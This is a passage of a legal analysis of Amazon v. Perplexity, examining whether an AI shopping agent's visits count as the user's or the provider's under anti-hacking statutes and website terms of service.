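Amazon's best argument addressed this point. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon as arguing that Perplexity's servers purposefully navigate the Amazon store through the user's computer. Perplexity, on this argument, could no more deny accessing the store than an arsonist could blame the postman for a mail bomb. Amazon is right that someone can access a computer through another person's machine. A hacker who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into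 a bank's computers has surely accessed them, even if only the laptop contacted them. But the laptop's owner doesn't know about the break-in and the postman doesn't know about the bomb, whereas a Comet user has asked for the kettle and started the software that buys it.

The two sides also disagreed about what the Assistant resembles. Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout, and argued that any intent to enter the protected parts of the store belonged to the user. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to Rijo, the panel did not decide which comparison was better. Neither fits very well, because autofill only enters what the user has already saved, whereas the Assistant may decide which of thirty kettle listings to open. A human shopper sent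 by Perplexity, meanwhile, would be a person to whom the CFAA could apply.

### The rule of lenity and the user's own exposure

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, even though this was a civil case. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, the shoppers who let it use their accounts had helped, and they might be criminally liable themselves. The panel thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that. It also called Amazon's reading "a novel interpretation" far from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking.

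The ruling may not make users safer, though. The judges worried that shoppers could be prosecuted as helpers, so they treated the shoppers as the ones who access Amazon's computers. In comments accompanying McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what this means for shoppers and whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against its own customers.

The legal risk to most customers looks small because they have a valid password and Amazon's permission to use it. After Van Buren, it would be hard to show that shopping with software Amazon doesn't allow made their access unauthorized. A customer whose account Amazon had closed, or whom Amazon had personally told to stay out, would be at greater risk, in a position closer to that of Power or Nosal's associates.

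### The California claim

Amazon had some reason to expect more from the CDAFA, which defines access to include causing input to a computer. The panel accepted that this definition may be broader than the federal one, but said that the inquiry still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access", and that this person was again the user. Amazon's two claims would therefore "rise and fall together". This reasoning is less convincing than the federal part of the ruling. Two people can cause the same event, so finding that the user caused the access does not show that Perplexity did not. A state court considering the same design might read the statute differently, and the California Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of California statutes.

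### Whether Amazon was being harmed

Besides having a good case, a company that wants a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Chesney had found for Amazon on all three of these requirements, and the panel disagreed with her on each.

Amazon's main evidence of harm was that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse. The panel considered this a more abstract injury than the goodwill a store loses when customers do not receive the product they ordered. The panel added that dissatisfied customers would blame the Assistant, because they had chosen to use it. This seems plausible if the complaint is that the Assistant skipped Amazon's recommendations. It is less plausible if four kettles arrive instead of one, since the customer will probably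 ask Amazon to take three back, whoever was at fault.

Amazon had also argued that the Assistant created cybersecurity risks, but the panel found its evidence limited. Once the hacking claims looked weak, Amazon had little else to support an injunction. An injunction against conduct that probably broke neither statute "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to SCC Online's summary.

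### The two Facebook cases

Each company had an earlier decision that supported its position, and both decisions involved Facebook. Amazon relied on Power Ventures. A three-judge panel cannot normally overrule an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, so Smith and his colleagues had to explain why Power Ventures did not control the result.

The judges ruled for Perplexity without overturning Power Ventures. They pointed out that the earlier court had spent most of its analysis on authorization. According to Ropes & Gray, that court had assumed access without much discussion. The assumption was reasonable because Power had sent requests to Facebook from its own IP addresses. The record before the panel did not show Perplexity doing anything similar. McCarthy notes that some people had hoped the panel would overturn the older case outright.

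The other decision was Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal (2022), from a federal district court in California. People installed BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice, on their own computers, and it collected data that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already sent to their browsers. The court held that a later version of the extension did not access or communicate with Meta's servers, and so declined to find a violation of the CFAA.

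The Assistant falls between the two. The panel acknowledged that it "appears to do more than passive data collection", since it makes the browser request new pages from Amazon and place orders. But as with UpVoice, the company behind the software never contacted the website from its own servers, and the panel gave this similarity more weight than the difference.

BrandTotal's extension also shows why groups with no interest in online shopping took part in the appeal. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supported Perplexity. According to the institute's summary, journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools, which often depend on volunteers who give the tools access to their accounts. On Chesney's reading, a platform that disliked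 such a study could make it unlawful by sending the researchers a letter. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives researchers a defense if their software runs in the volunteers' browsers. It does little for those whose own servers log in to the volunteers' accounts, because they are still in the same position as Power.

Five trade associations filed briefs as well. They represented software and information companies, retailers, digital publishers, news publishers and airlines.

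### What the panel left undecided

The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote. It confined the holding to "access" under the anti-hacking statutes, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the existing record, and it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on that question.

The largest question the ruling left open is authorization. Since Perplexity had not accessed anything, the panel did not have to decide whether Amazon's letter ended Perplexity's permission to be in customers' accounts, or whether a customer's consent could ever be enough. The first case about a remote agent will raise these questions again, because the provider's servers contact the website directly. The provider would then have to address Power Ventures, and the August ruling would help it little. Wilson Sonsini advises companies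 that make AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their customers visit.

The panel also did not review Amazon's claim to have lost at least $5,000, which Chesney had accepted. If the CFAA becomes an issue in the case again, Perplexity can still cite Van Buren to dispute the loss.

Amazon can still bring tort claims or enforce its terms of service. But the panel's footnote on those terms mentions Amazon's users, and a contract with them would not automatically bind Perplexity.

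The panel's most open-ended reservation concerns control. ZwillGen reports that the panel expressly declined to decide whether a company with a different degree of control over its AI agent might itself be accessing the websites the agent visits. The panel did not say how much control would be enough. The user of a shopping agent might approve every click, or might tell it to "keep the kitchen stocked" and not check on it for a month. In the second case, the user's computer would still send every request, but it would be harder to say that the user was carrying out "specific acts" on Amazon with some help.

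Goldman offers Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007) as a possible guide. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets quickly. As Goldman understands the facts, which he calls murky, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many IP addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman suggests the two results could be reconciled if a software company becomes responsible once it does enough to facilitate what its customers do, but he warns that nobody currently knows where that line is and that finding it will be expensive for defendants.

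### Back in the district court

Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) quotes Amazon's broader objection that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their secure systems. This objection has some merit, because a site operator that cannot use the CFAA against the provider of a local agent has to rely on its contracts with customers, tort law, or technical barriers that the provider may be able to bypass. But it concerns the ruling's consequences and does not show that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers. The court left the decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again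 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

After the appeal, the case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As Constantin (2026) puts it in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon says Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit "something its own servers contradicted". Constantin adds that the new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

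Amazon has not yet proved this allegation, and its importance depends on what the servers did. If they sent requests to Amazon themselves, the central fact in the August ruling would be wrong, and the case would look much more like Power Ventures. If they only gave the Assistant more detailed instructions than the judges had understood, or kept it working with less direction from the user, the ruling's description of who contacted Amazon would still be correct. Amazon would then have to argue that Perplexity had enough control to count as the one who entered, a question the panel declined to answer. A claim for breach of contract would avoid that problem, but Amazon would first have to show that Perplexity was bound by a contract.

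## Which test should decide whose visit it is?

The Ninth Circuit treats a visit as the user's when every request comes from the user's own computer, at least under the anti-hacking statutes. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) acknowledged "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. Lawyers disagree about whether the computer's location should matter so much. A court could instead ask whether the provider was acting for the account holder, or presume that it was until the site operator shows otherwise. It could also require the consent of both the user and the site.

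A court may need more than one of these tests, because a site operator suing under the CFAA has to prove both that the defendant entered its computers and that the entry lacked permission. Looking at whose machine made contact settles only who entered, and asking whether the user and the site agreed settles only permission. Courts in the Ninth Circuit currently need more than one test because Power Ventures is still binding there. If a remote agent's requests come from the provider's servers, the visit is probably the provider's, and the provider then needs permission from the site as well as the user.

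The choice of test hardly matters when an AI company makes purchases through its own accounts. Before Comet, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature let paying subscribers buy things on Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land (2026). No subscriber's login was involved, so Perplexity could not rely on a subscriber's right of access. The difficult cases are those in which the AI agent uses the user's own account.

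### Whose machine contacts the site

The architecture test depends on whose machine contacts the site, and even opponents can agree on the answer. According to Perplexity's appeal brief, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon's own expert found "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". A provider can also know before it releases a product whether its servers will contact other companies' websites, which is valuable when violating the statute can lead to prison. The test also fits the Supreme Court's definition of access as entering a computer system.

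A test based on where the browser runs can give different answers for the same errand. The shop sells the same $40 kettle to the same customer whether the clicks come from a laptop or a data center. Wu argues that such a test will not last, because providers are moving their AI agents onto their own servers. OpenAI, for example, described its ChatGPT agent as working on "its own virtual computer". A provider could also exploit the test by having a small program on the user's laptop send the requests while the provider's servers made every decision.

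Amazon says this is more or less what Perplexity did. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes an example from Amazon's petition for a rehearing, in which a user asks the Assistant to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon concludes that this user "never chose to visit the Amazon store". Perplexity's brief described a more involved user, who must turn on the Assistant, log in to Amazon as usual and separately authorize any purchase. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a user can approve an order at the checkout without having chosen the shop.

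The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's petition, complaining that the panel had not given weight to the evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The ruling leaves room for this kind of argument because the panel did not decide whether a provider might control an AI agent "in such a way as to gain entry".

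That reservation addresses the worry about thin software, but once control counts, a provider can no longer tell whose visit it is just by checking which machine sends the requests. Shumaker's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists facts that might change the result in a later case, including whether the provider starts the activity itself, controls the login credentials or gets around technical restrictions, and whether the AI agent works without a specific instruction. Most of these are matters of degree.

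### Who presses the button?

Copyright lawyers have faced a similar problem with machines that make copies on command. In comments accompanying McCarthy's post, Goldman says he uses the Cablevision case to ask his students who, if anyone, infringes copyright when a person browses the web. Cablevision offered a video recording service that stored recordings on its own equipment instead of in customers' homes. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button.

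The court treated the viewer as the one making the copies, even though Cablevision's machines did the copying. A remote agent's provider could therefore argue that a visit can be the user's even when it runs on the provider's hardware. But a viewer who presses "record" has already picked the program, while someone who asks an AI agent for a steel kettle leaves it to choose the listing, the seller and perhaps the shop. The comparison weakens as the agent makes more of the choices.

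Ticketmaster v. RMG shows how a software supplier can be treated as the actor even when its customers use the software. RMG relayed its customers' requests and lost to Ticketmaster, even though ticket brokers ran the software themselves, as Goldman understands it. He asks whether the August ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether RMG's loss suggests that Amazon should win on other legal theories.

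The relay offers a way to reconcile the cases. RMG's own network contacted Ticketmaster when it relayed requests, whereas Perplexity's network, on the record before the panel, never contacted Amazon. A provider that began routing a local agent's traffic through its own addresses to get past a shop's filter would look much more like RMG, even if the user's instructions stayed the same. The relay may explain only part of RMG's defeat, since Ticketmaster won on several legal theories.

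### Whose purposes the login serves

Kerr would apply a rule he proposed in 2016 for shared passwords and repeats in his post for Reason. Someone who gets a password from the account holder is authorized if, and only if, they are acting as the account holder's agent in the legal sense.

Kerr takes the rule from the law of physical trespass. In one case, a man gave an employee a key to his home to feed his pets. The employee later used the key to enter for another reason, and the court held that this was a trespass. Kerr's example of permitted access is his own assistant, who used his password to collect students' assignments from an email account. "Legally speaking, she was me," he writes. He contrasts her with a man named Rich, who wanted the financial information that LendingTree sold to its customers. Rich paid an employee of one of those customers for a password and used it for his own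 profit, so he was no more authorized than someone who had guessed it.

This rule protects people doing ordinary favors but not people who buy passwords. It also explains why Nosal's associates were in the wrong, since they borrowed the assistant's login to build their own business, not to run an errand for her. Its answer is less certain for Power Ventures, which sent messages with its users' agreement but to promote its own website.

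Kerr's rule does not fit easily with Ninth Circuit precedent. He reads Power Ventures and hiQ to mean that a site operator's objections count behind an authentication gate. If so, even a loyal helper may lose permission once the site objects. His rule is a proposal for how courts should read the statute, and a provider that relied on it today after receiving a letter like Facebook's would be taking a considerable risk.

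### Can the provider be the user's legal agent?

Kerr's rule concerns a human assistant, so applying it to AI agents takes an extra step. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law that courts often consult, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot hold rights or owe duties, so an AI agent cannot be anyone's legal agent. Wu therefore looks to the provider, which can be a legal agent because it is a company.

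An agency relationship requires the user to agree that the provider will act on their behalf and under their control, and the provider to agree to do so. A company that merely sells software usually makes no such agreement. Nobody thinks Apple becomes a shopper's legal agent because Safari fills in a delivery address. In the Ninth Circuit, Perplexity described its Assistant as "mere computer software" with no intent beyond what the user directs. That description helps the provider of a local agent argue that the user acted alone. But it also implies that no legal agent is involved, and if the user acted alone, Kerr's rule about lending a password to someone else is not needed.

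His rule matters more for a remote agent, whose provider logs in from its own servers with the user's password or cookie. The provider then looks more like a hired shopper. The user can set the task and stop it, which is about as much control as a client has over a travel agent. The provider may state in its terms that it is not the user's legal agent, but courts also look at how the parties deal with each other. A court could plausibly find agency on these facts, though that is harder to argue if the provider promises only access to its software.

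A provider that accepted this role would gain a defense but also take on duties. The Restatement requires a legal agent to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship. If two kettles suited the user equally well and the provider earned a commission on one, it could not secretly favor that one. It also could not use the user's order history to develop an advertising product without the user's consent. Wu points to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid them to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as an end in itself. This is some evidence that providers intend their AI agents to be loyal, but the rule covers what the model does during a task and doesn't stop the company from using the records afterward.

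A legal agent's authority is also limited to what the principal asked for and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to getting it. If the user asks for a kettle, opening the basket and reading the saved address are necessary. Checking last year's orders to see which model the user owned before may be incidental, but checking them to build a profile of the user is not.

An AI agent that orders four kettles instead of one is a hard case because it acts outside its instruction while trying to serve the user. If every act outside the provider's authority made the visit unauthorized, a software bug could count as hacking. The CFAA's requirement of intent should prevent that result in most cases, though it doesn't settle who pays for the extra kettles.

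### Presuming that the errand is the user's

Wu starts from Kerr's rule but shifts the burden of proof. If a provider's AI agent follows the user's directions, the provider would inherit the user's authorization, wherever its servers are, until the site operator shows that a particular access served the provider's own ends. Wu intends this presumption of inherited authorization to settle both who entered the site and whether they had permission. The provider also would not have to prove a formal agency relationship for each purchase.

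The closest precedent is Oracle v. Rimini Street, in which the visitor was a contractor working for account holders. Oracle kept millions of support files on a website that customers could enter only with their own login and after accepting its terms of use. Oracle once encouraged customers to download files with automated tools, but it banned robots, scrapers and other automated means after the volume of downloads strained its servers. Rimini stopped using such tools for about a year, then resumed and took hundreds of thousands of files for some product lines.

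A jury awarded two Oracle companies $14.4 million under the CDAFA and a similar Nevada statute. The trial judge had considered it irrelevant that Rimini's clients had given the company permission. In *Oracle USA v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reversed the award because liability under both statutes depended on whether Rimini had permission to take the files at all. In Wu's reading, that permission came from Rimini's clients.

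That reading is reasonable, because the logins belonged to the customers, but the court did not say it outright. It said Oracle permitted some access and taking, and that Rimini "indisputably" had authorization. The case also concerned a change in a website's general terms. A letter telling a named company to stay out, like the one Facebook sent Power, raises a different problem, and the judges said their decision was consistent with Power Ventures. The case therefore supports a provider whose AI agent ignores a general ban on automation more than one that has received such a letter.

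The copyright part of the same opinion was much less favorable to Rimini. Oracle's licenses allowed customers to hire a contractor to maintain their software, but Rimini had used one customer's license to prepare copies for others, including customers it hoped to win later. The court held that this work did not count as supporting the customer who held the license. The license for another Oracle product limited use to the customer's own "facilities", and Rimini had infringed by keeping copies on servers outside its customers' control. Rimini's permission therefore depended on whom the work served and, for one product, on who controlled the servers. The copyright rulings rested on the wording of the licenses, so they do not show what the CFAA requires.

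Wu also draws on California's wiretapping law. In Graham v. Noom (2021), a federal court treated a vendor that recorded a company's communications as "an extension" of that company, because the vendor did not use the data for itself. Courts have since divided on this, and in Ambriz v. Google (2025) a judge preferred a "capability test", which depends on whether the vendor is able to use the data for its own purposes. If courts adopted that test for AI agents, many providers would lose the presumption. Amazon (2025) complained in its letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Those terms don't prove that Perplexity used the data, and Wu finds nothing in the record to show that it used the sessions for its own commercial purposes.

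Even the uses that Perplexity acknowledges are not entirely clear-cut. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's brief said the company uses screenshots to complete the user's task and, when necessary, to identify software errors, and deletes them within 30 days. Fixing errors helps the company and future customers as well as the current user. Wu would end the presumption when the provider goes beyond what is instrumental to the user's "immediate command". Read strictly, that could make routine debugging unauthorized access. A more workable test would let a provider use a session to maintain the service the user asked for, but would treat using it to build something else as an independent purpose.

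Wu relies on Van Buren to argue that the choice of software should not affect a user's authorization. But the police sergeant in that case kept his authorization even though he searched the database in exchange for money, so the case also makes it harder to explain why an improper purpose should make a provider's access unlawful. A possible answer is that the sergeant had his own permission, while the provider has only what it borrows from the user. Kerr takes this view when he gives a third party narrower rights than the account holder. On this view, the provider's purpose helps determine whether it had any permission at all.

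### Requiring the site's consent as well

The dual consent test has the best support in Ninth Circuit precedent. In Power Ventures, the court required permission from both Facebook and its users, and Chesney applied the same rule to Perplexity. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, defended the test in a brief supporting Amazon, arguing that users cannot "pass along" their access rights to a third party once the site has told that party to stay out. Under this test, a user could send an AI agent only if the agent's provider had an agreement with the site.

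Publishers have a financial reason to insist on this. Some of their income comes from advertisers who want to reach people, and some from links that pay only if a reader follows them and buys something. Amazon has a similar interest. PPC Land reports that Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and mentions internal complaints that advertisers do not pay to show ads to "automated agents". A site may therefore lose money on a visit that ends in a sale, so turning away a paying customer's software is not in itself unreasonable.

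The software's provider is not necessarily a hacker. In his dissent in Nosal's case, Judge Reinhardt compared the account holder to a houseguest. He wrote that nobody would convict a man of breaking and entering if a houseguest had invited him in, "even if the homeowner objected", as quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Sharing Passwords Can Violate Criminal Anti-Hacking Laws*. Reinhardt would have accepted permission from either the computer's owner or a legitimate account holder, as Kerr explained in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The analogy is persuasive for a visitor who enters in good faith but weaker for one who refuses the homeowner's request to leave, though most people would still hesitate to call him a burglar.

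Under dual consent, the site also needs no reason to refuse. It could bar a password manager or an accessibility tool by writing to the company that makes it, at least if the company's servers take part in the visit. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes the same danger for research tools that volunteers let into their accounts. Even Chesney was uneasy about the rule she applied. According to PPC Land, she said at the hearing that people "ought to be allowed" to bring in such shopping assistants, and that she was "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute.

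Supporters can reply that the rule is narrower than this suggests. News/Media Alliance accepts that visiting only the public parts of Amazon's site would not in itself violate the CFAA. As a fallback, it proposes that access is unauthorized at least when a provider has received a ban and then misrepresents its AI agent to get in. This would not cover unwelcome software whose provider doesn't misrepresent it. Wu would reject even the fallback and calls a block like Amazon's "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code", because it targeted the user's choice of software while the user's credentials remained valid.

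Amazon might not want every site to have the same veto. According to PPC Land's account of Perplexity's brief, Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature uses an AI agent to complete purchases on other retailers' websites, often without the retailers' knowledge. The feature also listed Perplexity's own merchandise. This shows how a company can want to restrict incoming AI agents while sending out its own, though it doesn't prove that Amazon is wrong about the law.

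Sites can also object without accusing the provider of hacking, by acting against the customer's account. Schwarz writes that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts before changing course. A shop loses business when it suspends customers, which may be why Amazon preferred to sue Perplexity. But the prospect of that loss also discourages a site from objecting to software that does it little harm.

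### Four errands

The table below applies the tests to four errands inside a user's shopping account. In all four, the user's account is in good standing, and the shop has sent the provider a letter telling it to keep its AI agent out. The shop's login is assumed to count as an authentication gate. "Permitted" means only that the visit would not be unauthorized under the CFAA.

| Errand | Architecture | Agency | Presumption | Dual consent |
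|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local agent buys a kettle | The user's visit, so the letter to the provider has no effect | Permitted, because the login serves the user | Permitted | Not permitted |
| A remote agent buys a kettle | The provider's visit; a further test decides permission | Permitted if the provider is the user's legal agent | Permitted | Not permitted |
| A remote agent buys a kettle and opens extra pages to collect prices for its provider | The provider's visit; a further test decides permission | The purchase is permitted, the price collection is not | The purchase is permitted; the price collection is not, if the shop can prove its purpose | Not permitted |
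| A local agent runs for a month on the instruction "keep the kitchen stocked" | Probably the user's visit, unless the provider's control amounts to entry | Permitted while the purchases fit the instruction | Permitted unless the provider uses the sessions for its own ends | Not permitted |

Most of the disagreement comes from the letter. If the shop had never sent it, the ordinary kettle purchases would probably be lawful under any of these tests, because Power Ventures allows a company to rely on users' consent until the site objects. The letter changes the answer under dual consent, but not under the agency test or the presumption. Under the architecture test, its effect depends on where the browser runs.

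The remote agent that buys one kettle is therefore the best case for comparing the tests. It does nothing for its provider beyond the service the user requested, yet under current Ninth Circuit law the provider would probably lose if the shop had objected. The agency test and the presumption lead to a more sensible result here, because the statute is aimed at break-ins. A purchase doesn't become a break-in when the browser runs in a data center instead of on a laptop, though the customer may be harder to recognize.

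The tests come closest to agreeing on the price collector. Even a provider that invokes the user's authorization cannot easily explain why building its own price database was part of buying the kettle. Rimini similarly used one customer's license to prepare copies for others. The result could differ if the provider merely kept prices from pages that the AI agent had to open anyway, because the site could then challenge only the later use of the data. Collecting prices from public pages would also avoid the problem, since hiQ suggests that nobody needs permission under the CFAA to view them.

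Without a letter, the agency test and the presumption are stricter toward this provider than dual consent is. Under both, the price collection is unauthorized from the start, whereas under Power Ventures the provider might rely on the user's consent until the shop discovers the collection and objects.

The month-long errand is difficult because "keep the kitchen stocked" doesn't specify a shop or product. On day 20, the AI agent might choose a store where the user has an account but which they haven't thought about for a year. The user's computer still sends the requests, but Amazon's paper-towel argument is much stronger here than for a kettle the user asked for that morning. Under the agency test, a broad instruction can give broad authority, and people give human housekeepers similar discretion. Wu's phrase "immediate command" fits less well, since the only command may be weeks old. A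 court would learn more by asking whether the AI agent chose the store for its low price, which would have served the user, or because the store was paying the provider for customers, which may have served the provider instead.

### What the shop could see

The shop could observe some of these facts. Its logs show the account, the pages visited, and the time and source address of each request, and it knows whether it has sent a letter. An address in a data center suggests a remote agent, but a customer using a private network service might also appear to have one, and a provider could make a remote agent's traffic appear to come from a home. A series of product pages unrelated to the eventual order might suggest price collection or a shopper comparing kettles.

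Wu argues that a rule based on the software's location or the site's objection would depend on "facts no party can see at the moment of access". Many users may indeed not know where their AI agent's browser runs or what letters its provider has received. The claim is less true of the companies, because the provider knows where its software runs and both companies know about the letter.

The facts that matter under the agency test and the presumption are harder for the shop to find out. It never sees the user's instruction, and it cannot tell whether the provider keeps the data or is paid to favor a particular store. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's records. But the shop first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible claim. Amazon's engineers analyzed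 network traffic and browser data to create a "digital fingerprint" that identifies Comet. Amazon can use the fingerprint to tell that the Assistant is working in a customer's account, but not whether the customer asked it to shop at Amazon or only to buy paper towels.

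## Can a website ban agents through its terms of service?

A shop that cannot use the anti-hacking laws against the provider of a local agent can still try to restrict access through its terms of service. In a footnote that Goldman quotes in his comments on McCarthy's post, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon remains free to regulate access through terms "for its users". But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and the company that makes the AI agent may never have agreed.

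### Clicking, browsing and knowing

Courts sort online contracts by how the visitor agreed. In a click-wrap contract, the visitor ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms, usually when opening an account. In a browse-wrap contract, the site operator posts a link to the terms, often at the bottom of the page, and treats anyone who uses the site as having agreed.

Clicking to accept a website's terms usually creates a contract even if the person hasn't read them, but browsing alone often doesn't. In Berman v. Freedom Financial Network (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that terms bind a visitor who doesn't know about them only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice and the visitor does something that unambiguously shows agreement. The court ruled against the company, which had put its notice in tiny gray print.

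A visitor who does know the terms is in a different position. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for breaking terms that prohibited scraping. Bright Data collects data from public web pages and sells both the data and tools for collecting more. It responded, according to Courthouse News, that "Contract law enforces agreements, not one-sided demands." Bright Data had accepted X's terms when it registered an account in 2016, but said it had since closed the account. Judge William Alsup thought this made no difference, because Bright Data was a sophisticated company that knew the terms and kept scraping. By the same reasoning, a provider whose own servers keep visiting a shop after it receives a letter citing the shop's terms could hardly claim not to know them.

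A user who buys a kettle through their own account has almost certainly agreed to the shop's terms, but someone without an account who sends an AI agent to check the price on a public page probably hasn't.

### Amazon's clause on agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) include a section for customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", defined as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or company. The central rule is that "No Agent may access, use, or interact with Amazon Services" unless it "identifies itself" at all times. The agent must put the word "Agent" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request. It may not imitate human typing, solve puzzles meant to keep programs out, or get around a block.

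ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, lists the clause as unique among the 352 platforms it covers (*Agent Transparency and Access Requirements*). The clause was still in force in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use*.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, but doing so does not guarantee access. Amazon may limit any agent's access at its sole discretion, and the terms separately bar any agent that Amazon has asked to stay away.

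It also makes customers promise things that mostly depend on the software's provider. A shopper who installs an AI browser doesn't normally choose its user-agent string or the timing of its clicks, and may not know how either appears to Amazon. If the provider has chosen not to label the agent, the shopper can comply only by not using it on Amazon.

### The user agreed, but the provider built the software

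Schwarz argues that if anyone is violating Amazon's terms, it is the customers, because the clause covers people who deploy an agent and not third parties such as Perplexity. Schwarz is right about the customers, because a user who accepts the terms and then sends an unlabeled AI agent into the store has broken them, whether or not the visit is lawful under the CFAA.

The words "enable" and "cause the deployment" describe a provider rather well, but they don't contractually bind a company that never agreed to them. Amazon therefore has to show that the provider agreed to them in some way. It might point to an account the provider opened for itself. Perplexity once managed Prime accounts for its "Buy with Pro" feature, and opening such an account would normally involve accepting the terms. A court would still have to decide whether that acceptance covers what the company's software later does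 in other people's accounts.

Amazon could also argue, as X did against Bright Data, that Perplexity accepted its terms by using the service while knowing about them. The terms apply to anyone "using the Amazon Services", and Perplexity knew about them. But the Ninth Circuit has found that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's store. That finding concerns the anti-hacking statutes and does not control what "using" means in a contract, but Amazon would still have to explain how a company uses a store that its servers never contact. This would be easier to explain for a remote agent, because its provider's servers do contact the store.

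Amazon's customers also agree to the terms on behalf of "others who use any Amazon Service under your account". But people ordinarily cannot commit a stranger to a contract without the stranger's authority. Showing that the provider is the user's legal agent would not help Amazon much either, because a legal agent who openly acts for a named principal usually does not become a party to the principal's contract. Agency theory might give the provider permission to enter the site, but it would also tend to make the user, rather than the provider, responsible for the breach.

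### When scrapers were sued in contract

Most of the case law on banning automated visitors by contract concerns companies that copied pages for their own business. The best-known example is hiQ, which had held off LinkedIn's anti-hacking claim. In November 2022, Judge Edward Chen of the same California district court held that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited hiQ's scraping. He also held that hiQ had breached the agreement through contractors it hired to check people's identities while logged in to LinkedIn, who had used fake accounts. He left for trial hiQ's defense that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and tolerated it. The companies settled the next month, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop scraping.

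hiQ's loss shows that a visit can break a contract without being a break-in, and that a company can breach through people it sends. In the kettle case, though, it is the user who does the sending, so the precedent fits the user better than the provider.

Bright Data did better against Meta. It had Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta's terms prohibited automated data collection. Judge Chen ruled for Bright Data in January 2024 because he read those terms as governing only what people do while using their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. He also rejected the idea that the ban would bind former account holders forever. Four months later, Judge Alsup held Bright Data to X's terms, which were worded to cover anyone who merely viewed the site. Site operators can therefore draft terms that cover more than account use, at least for visitors who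 know about them.

X lost anyway. Its claims about access to its servers failed because California law requires a breach to cause damage, and X had not alleged any damage from the automated visits themselves. Its claims about copying and selling the data failed because Alsup held that federal copyright law displaced them. X's users own their posts and X holds only a nonexclusive license, yet X wanted to decide who could copy the posts. Alsup thought this would interfere with the users' rights, fair use by others, and the public's freedom to use facts.

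Most courts in such disputes ask whether the state-law right is equivalent to a right under copyright, according to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024). Judge Alsup instead asked whether enforcing the contract would undermine the Copyright Act. Very few courts had used this approach against website terms, according to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*.

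A later case reached the opposite result. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for scraping posts to train its models. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She found that each claim involved something beyond copying, such as getting past technical safeguards or violating the privacy promised to Reddit's users. She did not decide whether Reddit should win.

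Even if Alsup's approach spreads, it is unlikely to help a customer whose AI agent buys a kettle, because a rule that software must identify itself governs conduct inside an account and has little to do with copying. Amazon's separate ban on "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices" is more vulnerable, because nobody owns a fact such as a price.

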